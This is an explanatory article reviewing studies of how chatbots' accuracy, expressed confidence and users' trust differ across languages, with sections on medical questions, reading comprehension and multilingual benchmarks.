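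The difference between 11% and 18% may not be due to language alone. GPT-4o often gave no phrase despite the examples, and the researchers left those answers out. It added a phrase to 89% of its answers in French but only 29% in English and 23% in Mandarin, so the 11% and 18% may be based on rather different sets of questions.

### Relying on an answer or looking it up

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese, all of whom reported advanced proficiency. They left out Mandarin because the models hardly ever hedged in it. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question, they saw only the opening of a chatbot's reply, for example "I think it's...", and chose either to use the AI's answer or to look it up later.

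| Language | GPT-4o wrong when it sounded certain | People relied on answers that sounded certain | Wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the other two to estimate overreliance, which means accepting a chatbot's wrong answers. Out of 100 confident answers in Japanese, about 15 would be wrong, and people would rely on about 12 of those. The estimate combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions. It also assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. That had to be true in the experiment, where nobody saw the answers, but in everyday use people would reject some that looked implausible.

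The English figure is an average over all three groups, so the table partly compares different people. When the researchers compared each person's choices in their two languages, French speakers responded to the phrases much the same in French and English, so their low figure in the table probably reflects a cautious group of people. German speakers relied on strong phrases somewhat less in German than in English, while Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese.

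Japanese speakers relied more on GPT-4o's confident answers in the language where those answers were more often wrong. But the experiment gave them no feedback on which answers were wrong, so they had no chance to learn about the difference in error rates.

Whether people trusted the answers too much depends on the model and the stakes. About 85% of GPT-4o's confident answers in Japanese were correct, which may be good enough for a quiz but not for the dose of a medicine. For the smaller Llama model, the same calculation gives 55 wrong answers accepted per 100 confident ones in Japanese and 25 in English, which is too many for almost any purpose.

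### Why more hedging in Japanese did not protect readers

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, compared with about 4% in English. But Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging did not protect them as it would have if they had treated a hedge as the same warning in both languages.

The likely reason is that Japanese speakers routinely soften what they say. One of GPT-4o's most common hedges in Japanese was *to omou*, "I think", which people often add to statements they are fairly sure of. Because such hedges are so common, a reader may take it as ordinary politeness, whereas "I think it could be" in English suggests real doubt.

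Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedging and the extra reliance cancel each other out, but their estimate of overreliance covers only confident answers, so it doesn't show the overall effect. Still, a developer who tested hedges only on English readers would underestimate how much Japanese readers rely on hedged answers.

Chatbots rarely say how certain they are unless prompted. According to earlier research that the paper cites, people rely on a plain statement even more than on one that expresses strong certainty. In everyday use, the greater risk may therefore come from answers that give no indication of certainty.

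### Confidence in newer models

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on reliance with a current chatbot, but newer studies cover parts of it. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of certainty in seven languages. Seven to ten people per language then estimated how confident the AI seemed in each answer. Japanese raters gave lower estimates for phrases expressing strong certainty than raters in the other six languages.

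This can be consistent with the earlier result, because a person can think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still rely on it. The researchers also excluded raters who gave estimates above 60% for phrases meant to express low certainty. That rule removes careless raters, but it could also remove people who read a hedge as politeness. Only nine Japanese raters were left, which is too few to establish how Japanese readers interpret hedges.

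Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions per language. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration was best in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. The models' expressed confidence was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It matched accuracy worst when expressed as a percentage, so asking a chatbot for its confidence as a percentage is a poor way to check an answer.

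In languages with less text online, a model's confidence may be an even weaker guide to whether its answer is correct. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models in English and 16 African languages. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models were more confident in the correct one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages. Guessing would give 50%. If a model skipped the questions it was least sure of until its error rate was as low as in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

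Part of the reason may be that the questions were harder for the models in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only English questions hard enough to bring English accuracy down to the level of those languages, the difference almost disappeared. Either way, the model's confidence does little to warn users of a wrong answer. The training that turns a model into an assistant may make this worse. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), that training made models more confident in low-resource languages without making them more accurate.

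### Charity advertisements in English and Spanish

The other experiment, in *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), examined whether people judge a chatbot separately in each language. It was based on choice independence, a principle from rational choice theory. Under this principle, someone who prefers lottery X to lottery Y should still prefer X after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery Z. Applied to chatbots, the principle means that people should decide how much to use an assistant in English by how well it works in English, regardless of how well it works in Spanish.

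The researchers recruited 32 bilingual people whose jobs involve writing, such as journalists and teachers. Each wrote one advertisement in English and one in Spanish for the wildlife charity WWF, and the most persuasive ads earned bonuses. Sixteen people started in English and 16 in Spanish, and each group was half native English speakers and half native Spanish speakers. The assistant ran on a small Llama 3.1 model in August 2024. In the researchers' own tests, this model followed instructions better and scored higher on a persuasion test in English, but it paraphrased equally well in both languages.

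The main measure was how often people asked the assistant to draft new text. For the English advertisement, those who started in English made 28 such requests in total, while those who had already written in Spanish made 10, or 64% fewer (t = 2.2, p = 0.04).

For the Spanish advertisement, people who had already used the assistant in English asked for more drafts than those who started in Spanish (t = 2.58, p = 0.017). Those who started in English also wrote English advertisements that were 14.7% more similar to the assistant's text, but similarity in the Spanish advertisements was almost the same regardless of order. Use of the assistant's less popular features showed no clear pattern.

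### What groups of 16 can show

This is weak evidence that a poor experience in Spanish discourages people from using the assistant in English. The 28 and 10 requests average 1.75 and 0.63 per person. If the test compared these averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.2 requests, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Statistically significant results from such small groups also tend to exaggerate effects.

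The two significant results are not independent, because they come from the same two groups of people. Those who started in English asked for more drafts in both languages. The order of the languages could explain this, but so could a few people in that group who like drafting with AI. The groups differed by only 18 requests for the English advertisement, so two or three such people could account for much of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the number of writers was limited, because suitable bilingual people were hard to find.

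If the effect is real, it may still be rational. The same model worked in both languages, so someone disappointed by its Spanish had some reason to expect less from its English. It would be a mistake to keep avoiding the model after seeing that its English was good. Participants tried the English version in a tutorial before the second advertisement, but one more task is too little to show whether they would have changed their minds.

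In a second experiment, 720 people in the US each divided £1.50 between themselves and WWF, most after reading one of the advertisements. Donations did not depend on which language the writers had started in, so using the assistant less did no measurable harm. But donations varied little between advertisements of any kind, so the experiment was a poor test for harm.

### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

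A larger study by the same researchers supports the idea that experience with an AI in one setting affects trust in another, though it varied tasks instead of languages. For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested 240 adults in the US with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. People who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next.

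The participants saw the correct answer after every question. They adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the rules of probability. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they probably learn even more slowly how reliable a chatbot is in each of their languages.

People may trust confident answers too much in all of their languages, and switching to English doesn't solve that. In the first experiment, bilingual people relied on two-thirds of the confident English answers without seeing them. Carry-over is a different problem because it can make trust too low as well as too high. Someone disappointed by answers in Spanish may avoid a good English assistant, and someone used to good answers in English may accept poor ones in Papiamentu.

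The second mistake is probably more dangerous when facts matter, because the person acts on a wrong answer. No one has measured how common it is. Biswas and colleagues point out that a larger difference in quality might either increase the carry-over or make it easier for people to judge each language separately.

### The same text in two languages

A more direct test would show bilingual people the same complete chatbot answer in one of their languages, chosen at random, and ask whether they believe it. Similar experiments have used other kinds of text or compared different groups of people.

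In *Cross-lingual effects of AI-generated content on human work*, people wrote work emails with or without AI help. The help did not affect writers' confidence in the quality of their English emails, but it lowered confidence in Arabic emails by 0.33 standard deviations and raised it in Chinese emails by 0.37. The study attributes this to cultural differences in how people see AI, though the quality of the help in each language might also matter. People's language skills may also affect trust. In *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026), language fluency predicted how much students at four universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan trusted AI.

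News stories provide a closer comparison. Over ten weeks in 2024, Erlich, Aslett and colleagues showed bilingual adults in Ukraine true and false news stories in Ukrainian or Russian (*How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation*, 2025). People who preferred Ukrainian believed stories about 0.2 standard deviations less when they were in Russian. People who preferred Russian believed false stories more when they were in Ukrainian, though this result was less robust.

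During a war with Russia, the choice of language has a political meaning that English usually lacks for an Italian or a Korean, so these effects may not be the same size with chatbots. But reading in the less preferred language lowered belief in true stories as much as in false ones, so people became more sceptical but no better at telling which stories were true.

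## Medical questions in English and other languages

Studies that asked chatbots the same health questions in several languages have reached very different results. In one study, doctors rated English answers accurate far more often than Spanish ones, while other studies found almost no difference between English and Chinese. Most of the large gaps come from older or smaller models and from languages with little text online, though the gap between English and Spanish is harder to explain.

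### GPT-3.5 in 2023

In 2023, Hindi speakers, at least, had good reason to ask health questions in English. For *Better to Ask in English* (2023), Jin, Chandra and colleagues put 2,070 questions to GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The questions came from three English collections with reference answers from medical sources: HealthQA (1,134 questions based on articles from the health website Patient), MedicationQA (690 questions, mostly about medicines, that people had sent to the US website MedlinePlus) and LiveQA (246 questions from sites linked to the US National Institutes of Health). The researchers machine-translated the questions into the other three languages.

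GPT-3.5 judged the correctness of its own answers by comparing each one with the reference answer and choosing one of four labels. The table shows totals across the three collections.

| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the reference | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
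| Neither similar nor contradictory | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradictory | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

The paper reports that GPT-3.5 was 5.82 times more likely to give an incorrect answer outside English. That figure is the average of nine ratios, one for each language in each collection, and several are based on only three contradictory answers in English. Over all the questions, Spanish had 18 more contradictory answers than English, or fewer than one per hundred questions. Hindi had 100 more than English, or about one per twenty questions.

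GPT-3.5 rated 90% of its own English answers above the reference, but a model may rate its own work too highly. The researchers therefore asked medical experts to check 103 of its ratings in each language. The experts agreed with about 94% of the ratings in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. They saw GPT-3.5's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them, and the researchers found only one expert for Hindi.

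To measure consistency, the researchers asked each question ten times and compared the answers. Depending on the measure, the answers were up to 9% less alike in Spanish than in English, up to 28% less in Chinese and up to 51% less in Hindi. Most of this variation was in the wording. When the researchers compared the meaning of answers to the LiveQA questions, even the Hindi answers were only 3% less alike than the English ones.

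Verifiability measured how well GPT-3.5 could tell a correct answer from a wrong or irrelevant one. On HealthQA, it scored 0.85 out of 1 in both English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi. On LiveQA, it scored lower in all three other languages than in English. These results gave Hindi speakers a much stronger reason to switch to English than they gave Spanish speakers.

### Fourteen questions about digestion

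ChatGPT-4o did far worse in Spanish than in English in *Lost in Translation?*, a study by Suvarnakar, Singh and colleagues published in March 2026. They took 14 questions that patients might ask a gastroenterologist, such as how to prepare for a colonoscopy, and asked a January 2025 version of the chatbot each one once per language. Two translators worked independently on the Spanish questions and a third expert reviewed them, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the gap.

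Twelve bilingual gastroenterologists scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as accurate. In English, 73.3% of the 168 ratings were above 5, compared with 39.9% in Spanish. The raters also scored reliability, which here mainly meant credible sources, evidence and clear presentation. For reliability, 43% of the English ratings and 25% of the Spanish ones were above 5.

These are percentages of ratings, and there were only 14 answers in each language. If ChatGPT had written a better Spanish answer to one question on a second attempt, 12 ratings could have changed at once. Six of the 14 questions account for about 70% of the difference in average accuracy scores, and four showed no significant difference.

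| Question | English accuracy | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| When should I get tested for colon cancer? | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| What is the management of GERD (acid reflux)? | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| How do I reduce my risk of getting colon cancer? | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| What are the symptoms of colon cancer? | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Can I continue my blood thinners while getting a colonoscopy? | 5.3 | 2.5 |

The cutoff at 5 also makes the gap look larger. Every English answer had an average score above 5, compared with nine of the Spanish ones. Across all 14 questions, the average was 7.8 out of ten for English and 5.9 for Spanish.

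The raters did not know the purpose of the study, but they read the answers in the original language. If they expected ChatGPT to be worse in Spanish, that could have lowered the Spanish scores.

The raters agreed with each other more about the accuracy of the Spanish answers (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about that of the English answers (0.47). Suvarnakar and colleagues suggest that weaker answers leave less room for interpretation. Another likely reason is that this measure rises when the answers differ more in quality. Average scores ran from 2.5 to 9.0 in Spanish but only from 5.3 to 9.4 in English, so the raters may have disagreed just as much about each Spanish answer as about each English one.

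Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives a median accuracy score of 6 for Spanish, but if half of the ratings were 6 or higher, at least half should have counted as accurate. The 6 does match the 14 average scores, so it may be the median of those averages rather than of the individual ratings. For blood in the stool, the text gives almost equal scores in both languages, but the order of the questions implies 7.5 in English and 3.2 in Spanish.

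By contrast, *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports no significant difference between ChatGPT-4o's English and Chinese answers in accuracy, completeness or comprehensibility. Chatbots usually do at least as well in Spanish as in Chinese, so a general weakness in Spanish would be surprising.

### Nine languages and fourteen models

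A larger test, *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), came out in August 2026. It contains the same 1,000 medical items in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. Three hundred items are multiple-choice questions from four collections, mostly of exam questions. Another 300, from two collections, test inference, for example whether a statement follows from a patient's notes or contradicts them. The other 400 are open questions.

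The researchers tested 14 models on the multiple-choice and inference items. Five were proprietary, available only through their developers' services. For each model, they calculated average accuracy in the six languages with more text online and in the three with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The last column of the table shows the difference between these two averages. The other columns show averages of the published scores for the six collections.

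| Model | English | Spanish | Thai | Swahili | Zulu | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 78.6% | 1.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 80.9% | 2.4 points |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 77.6% | 3.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 78.6% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 5.5 points |
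| Qwen3-32B (thinking mode) | 81.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 65.6% | 30.3% | 21.7 points |

The gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points for the proprietary models understate the problem in the weakest language, Zulu, where these models scored between 6 and 13 points below their own English results. In Spanish they were never more than two points behind, which could be due to chance with 600 questions.

Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, did almost as well in Thai as in English but much worse in Zulu. On one set of inference questions with two options, it scored 35% in Zulu, below the about 50% expected from guessing. This may be because it often failed to give a usable answer.

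Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The drop in Thai was slightly smaller than in Japanese or Chinese, even though *HealMed* puts Thai in the group of languages with less text. The three models specialised for medicine still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points between the two groups.

### Free answers from newer models

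Patients usually ask a chatbot for an explanation and advice rather than giving it four options to choose from. In several studies from 2026, specialists graded answers of this kind from newer models.

The study with the most recent models is *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, by Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026). They asked ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and three Chinese models 36 questions, in English and Chinese, about a disease in which bone in the hip joint dies. Two orthopaedic specialists scored the 432 answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model's median score for clinical accuracy was 5 out of 5 in both languages.

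The answers differed more in how much practical guidance they gave patients. ChatGPT tended to give less in Chinese than in English. ChatGPT and Claude each left out a minor safety point in five of 36 Chinese answers, compared with one of 36 English answers. Across all six models, there were 16 such omissions in 216 Chinese answers and 8 in 216 English answers. The specialists found no serious safety problems in either language, and four answers in each contained invented or unsupported facts. All six models wrote answers that were too difficult for patient information in both languages.

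Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, tested five chatbots in March 2026 on medical emergencies at the dentist's. The chatbots answered correctly 93.5% of the time in English, 92.9% in Chinese and 92.4% in Arabic. The best language depended on the model. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 95.3% in Chinese and 92.1% in English, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% in English and 90.8% in both Chinese and Arabic. The researchers collected 27,300 answers but used only 130 questions, which they repeated every day for a week. They treated the repeats as independent in their statistical tests, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

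Chatbots were already accurate in both English and Chinese on simpler questions in May 2025. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. The chatbots were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, and the overall effect of language was not significant. Scores this high leave little room for a difference between the languages, and guessing would get about half of the questions right.

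In one study, chatbots' replies to orthodontic questions scored lower in Turkish than in English. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, wrote 60 messages from imaginary patients with braces or similar treatment and sent them to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in May 2026. Three Turkish orthodontists scored the replies for accuracy, safety, empathy and three other qualities. The English replies averaged 3.92 out of 5 and the Turkish replies 3.51, and the English replies scored higher on all six qualities.

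Those averages leave out 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish replies, which broke off partway. The researchers had limited every reply to 2,000 tokens, which Turkish may have used up faster, but they did not record why these replies stopped. A patient would at least notice that a reply was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

Longer replies also got higher scores, and GPT-4o's replies averaged 190 words in Turkish and 288 in English. Ozcan and Allaf report that the gap in scores remained after they adjusted for length. But Turkish often expresses in one word what takes several in English, so word counts are a poor way to compare the length of replies in the two languages.

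Almost all of the chatbots tested in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* also had higher overall scores in English than in German. They were asked how to adjust doses for older patients with reduced kidney function. English can therefore have a small advantage even over languages with plenty of text, particularly on specialised questions.

### Why the results differ so much

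Newer models explain much of the improvement since GPT-3.5, but a model's release date is a poor predictor of how well it handles other languages. Qwen3-32B and o4-mini both came out in April 2025, yet the gap between the two groups of languages was 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 3.7 for o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the 14 models, had the largest gap of the five proprietary ones. Age is also a weak explanation for ChatGPT-4o's low Spanish scores, because o4-mini came out only three months after the version in that study and scored almost the same in Spanish as in English.

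The type of question matters because a multiple-choice test only checks whether a model picks the right option. A free answer to an open question can contain the right diagnosis and still omit a warning or recommend the wrong next step. Bashah and colleagues found that 94.3% of multiple-choice answers and 91.5% of answers to open questions were correct. That difference is too small to explain the Spanish result, and the free answers about hip disease were equally accurate in English and Chinese. Free answers seem to reveal differences in completeness and practical advice that multiple-choice tests miss, but they don't necessarily show large gaps in accuracy.

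How the answers are marked has a larger effect. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.5 scored answers to the open questions from 1 to 5. It gave GPT-5.4's answers an average of 4.10 in English, 4.23 in Zulu and 4.57 in Chinese, which would make English the worst language to use with that model, but it gave Qwen3-32B's answers 4.15 in English and 2.06 in Zulu.

Medical experts who marked a sample of the same answers agreed closely with GPT-5.5 in Thai, but gave the Japanese answers an average of 4.68, compared with GPT-5.5's 3.93. This gap is larger than any difference between GPT-5.4's average scores in the nine languages. The experts marked only 45 answers in each language they checked, and none in English, Swahili or Zulu, so GPT-5.4's good score in Zulu is weak evidence that its Zulu answers were good. Automatic markers can also favour answers in the language of their marking instructions, as *Judging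 the Judges* (2026) found with Spanish health questions.

Human marking can also skew the comparison between languages. In the dental study, different reviewers marked each language, so a strict reviewer could have lowered the score for a whole language. Suvarnakar and colleagues avoided this by having the same doctors mark both languages, but those doctors could still have had different expectations of each.

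Even a translation that looks good can also change the results. In *HealMed*, experts rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average and changed about 5% of the words. Yet the models' scores on the corrected and uncorrected multiple-choice and inference questions differed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with some scores higher after correction and others lower. Some of this difference is chance, because the models answered each question only once and their answers vary. Still, a difference of that size could hide or double the proprietary models' gaps between languages. Jin and colleagues also used machine translation, so some of GPT-3.5's errors in Hindi may have come from the way the questions were translated.

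None of these causes fully explains the gap between 73.3% and 39.9%. The small number of answers, the cutoff and the raters' expectations probably all contributed, and ChatGPT may really have answered some questions worse in Spanish. Repeating the study with several answers to each question would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

### What a patient with a current model can infer

Someone who uses a leading chatbot in Spanish, German, Portuguese or Chinese has little reason to expect many more correct facts by switching to English. The evidence is strongest for exam-style questions and for Chinese. There is less evidence for long answers in Spanish, and the only detailed comparison of these used a version of ChatGPT from January 2025.

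Patients may still get a less complete answer in their own language. The omissions in the Chinese answers about hip disease were minor, and a follow-up question may fill such gaps, for instance by asking which symptoms need urgent care or what to avoid while taking a medicine. Patients can understand the reply more easily if they ask in the language they know best.

Zulu speakers who know English well still get clearly better answers in English, even from the best models in *HealMed*. For Swahili, the advantage of English was only about two to five points with the proprietary models, but 16 points with Qwen3-32B. It therefore helps patients to know which model a health app runs on, because a small open model may do well in English and fail in Zulu. Even a model described as "medical" may not handle other languages well.

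These studies used clear questions prepared by researchers or translators, so they don't show how much less accurate the answers would be if a patient described symptoms in imperfect English.

Good medical advice also depends on the country. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted 79 patient consultations to the Japanese health system, with physicians checking the result, and tested 18 models on them. The models were weakest at taking account of context and meeting criteria specific to Japan. A patient who asks in English should therefore name the country where they will be treated.

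For some questions, a chatbot's answers aren't safe enough in either language. In the gastroenterology study, ChatGPT's answer about continuing blood thinners during a colonoscopy had the lowest accuracy score in both English and Spanish. Stopping blood thinners can cause a clot and continuing them can cause bleeding, so patients should ask their doctor.

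## General tests with the same tasks in many languages

Outside medicine, the size of the language gap depends heavily on how a test scores the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the best Claude model of late 2026 does almost as well in 14 other languages as in English, according to *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation. But when da Silva and Eicher had five recent models write their own answers to questions about an article, the models scored 13% lower with a Portuguese version of the article than with the English one.

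### The same articles in 18 languages

Da Silva and Eicher kept the questions and answers in English, whatever the language of the article, to measure only how well the models read. A model therefore lost no points for writing clumsy Fon (a language of Benin). This is like giving a chatbot a Portuguese letter and asking about it in English. The experiment doesn't cover how well a model writes Portuguese, which also matters to people who ask in Portuguese.

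The 150 articles came from the Watchtower Online Library, which carries publications of Jehovah's Witnesses. Human translators translate them into many languages that have little other text online, so poor machine translation cannot explain the gap.

The word-overlap score is twice the number of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. Suppose the reference answer is "to comfort grieving parents" and a model writes "she wrote it to comfort parents". The two answers share three words and contain ten in total, so the score is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. A correct answer loses points if its wording differs from the reference, so the average of 0.456 for English articles doesn't mean that the models got most questions wrong.

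Da Silva and Eicher used Portuguese as a second point of comparison because it has a lot of text online. They subtracted the Portuguese gap from the gap for each of the other languages and called the result the net gap. For Fon, this is 0.104 − 0.061 = 0.043. The table shows results for the more demanding questions, which require a model to draw an inference, combine several paragraphs or explain the article's purpose.

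| Language of the article | Score | Gap to English | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.456 | – | – |
| Swahili | 0.411 | 0.045 | −0.016 |
| Portuguese | 0.395 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Average of the 16 other languages | 0.379 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Fon | 0.352 | 0.104 | 0.043 |
| Aymara | 0.347 | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.336 | 0.120 | 0.059 |

The 16-language average includes Swahili and the last three rows. It weights each language equally, so the gap differs slightly from the 0.078 across all answers combined. The gap in Portuguese is already about four-fifths of the average gap.

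Part of the Portuguese gap probably comes from wording. A language model wrote these questions and reference answers from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can copy the same words, while one that reads the Portuguese version has to translate and may choose synonyms. Consistent with this, the gap was largest (0.242) when a model only had to pick out a stated fact, where copying helps most. On questions that asked the model to verify a statement, which don't depend on wording, accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points lower outside English.

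The net gap is useful because models have to translate from both Portuguese and Quechua, so the wording problem affects both. The average gap is only 0.016, but it combines languages in which models did better than in Portuguese with others in which they did much worse.

For the weakest languages, even the net gap understates the problem. In a small additional test with 36 questions and four of the models, da Silva and Eicher left out the article. The models still scored 0.285, from general knowledge and guessing. Adding the English article raised the score by 0.147 and the Portuguese one by 0.087, but the Fon article raised it by only 0.006. The models got almost nothing from the Fon articles, so a score of 0.352 overstates how much they understood.

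### How the gap varies with the material and the model

The gap was larger with other questions and texts. It was 0.152 on questions that the publisher's own writers had prepared for readers, and 0.136 for the three models tested on FLORES-200, a standard collection of translated texts. The order of the languages was similar, with Fon, Aymara and Quechua again having the largest gaps, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact size of any gap.

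People also compared pairs of answers by the same model to the same question, one based on a language with more text online and the other on a language with less. When they chose one of the two, they preferred the answer based on the language with more text in 85 of 138 cases (62%). They agreed poorly with each other when rating single answers, so those ratings are weak evidence of how large the difference was.

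Most of the lost quality seems to come from incomplete answers. In a sample chosen to include many weaker answers, an AI grader classed 64% of the answers based on non-English articles as correct. Another 23% left something out, 7% added something the article did not support, and 1.5% contradicted it. These figures are rough, because human raters agreed with the grader only about half the time, but they resemble the results for hip disease, where Chinese answers left out minor safety points more often than English ones.

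All five models scored higher in English than in the other languages. The gap was 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.063 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.078 for Kimi K3, 0.084 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse answers in the other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gap but also the highest English score, 0.489, so it still scored 0.388 in the other languages, slightly above the five-model average of 0.378. For someone choosing a model for a Nepali document, scores in Nepali are therefore more useful than gaps.

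### Developers' scores and change over time

Anthropic reports each model's score on Global-MMLU as a percentage of that model's English score. Global-MMLU is a 42-language version of a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. In Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French and German, late-2026 Claude models reach 97.4% to 99.8% of their English scores.

An earlier version of the table from Anthropic covered five older Claude models. Here are the languages for which the two versions can be compared:

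| Language | Five older models | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 93.5–96.9% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Korean | 93.3–96.7% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 92.4–96.8% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 90.4–95.7% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 78.3–91.1% | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 52.7–80.3% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

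These percentages are relative to each model's English score, not percentage points. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, for example, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba (87.0% of 90%), a gap of almost 12 points. For Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives a gap of just over one point. As with medical questions in Zulu, the benefit of switching to English therefore depends heavily on the model.

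The improvement is largest in Yoruba, where the older models did worst. Even Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the newer models, comes closer to its English score in Yoruba than any of the older models did. The older models were tested on a different translation, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a rise from at most 80.3% to 98.5%. The gaps in major languages are also much smaller than in 2023, when Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 10 to 20 points lower on common-sense questions in other languages than in English.

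All the newer scores come from models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason longer before they answer. Everyday chatbot answers often involve less reasoning, and the gaps may then be larger. Anthropic also left out questions that a model did not answer or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for each score. That is more than the gap between English and Spanish for Fable 5.2, so differences of a few tenths of a percent mean little.

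On Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 1.3% lower in Portuguese than in English. The slightly older Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 16% on da Silva and Eicher's articles. The update may explain some of the difference, but open answers also leave more room for omissions than multiple-choice ones, and the word-overlap score penalises harmless changes of wording. For someone who wants correct facts in Portuguese, the real loss is probably between the two figures.

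### The test that put Polish first

In November 2025, news reports such as Euronews's *Polish to be the most effective language for prompting AI* (Bolanowski, 2025) claimed that Polish was the best language for talking to AI. The claim came from OneRuler, a test of how well models handle very long texts in 26 languages, presented in *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025).

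In five of the seven tasks, the models searched for a planted sentence. The researchers took a book in each language and inserted a sentence such as "The special magic number for 'apple' is 4,817." Then they asked the model for the number for that word. Some versions included several such sentences, and in one version the right sentence was missing and the model had to answer "none". In the other two tasks, the models had to name the ten most common words in a long list.

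Six models were tested in every language, among them Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, which are all now several generations old. The texts were about 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens long. The longest is a little over 100,000 words in English, the length of a substantial novel.

The famous ranking covers only the search tasks at the two longest lengths. Polish came first with 88%, and English was sixth with 83.9%. Russian, French, Italian and Spanish came in between, according to the news site Notes from Poland. Chinese had the fourth-lowest score, 62.1%, even though there is far more Chinese text online than Polish.

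These results give no reason to ask ordinary questions in Polish. Marzena Karpińska, one of the researchers, said of the claim that Polish is superior for prompting, "We have not researched this at all." In Science in Poland's *Polish language not ‘superior’ for AI prompting, researchers say*, she compared the task to using the search function in a text editor. Finding a planted number doesn't require knowledge of medicine or tax law, or the ability to give advice. Karpińska also said the difference between Polish and English was not statistically significant.

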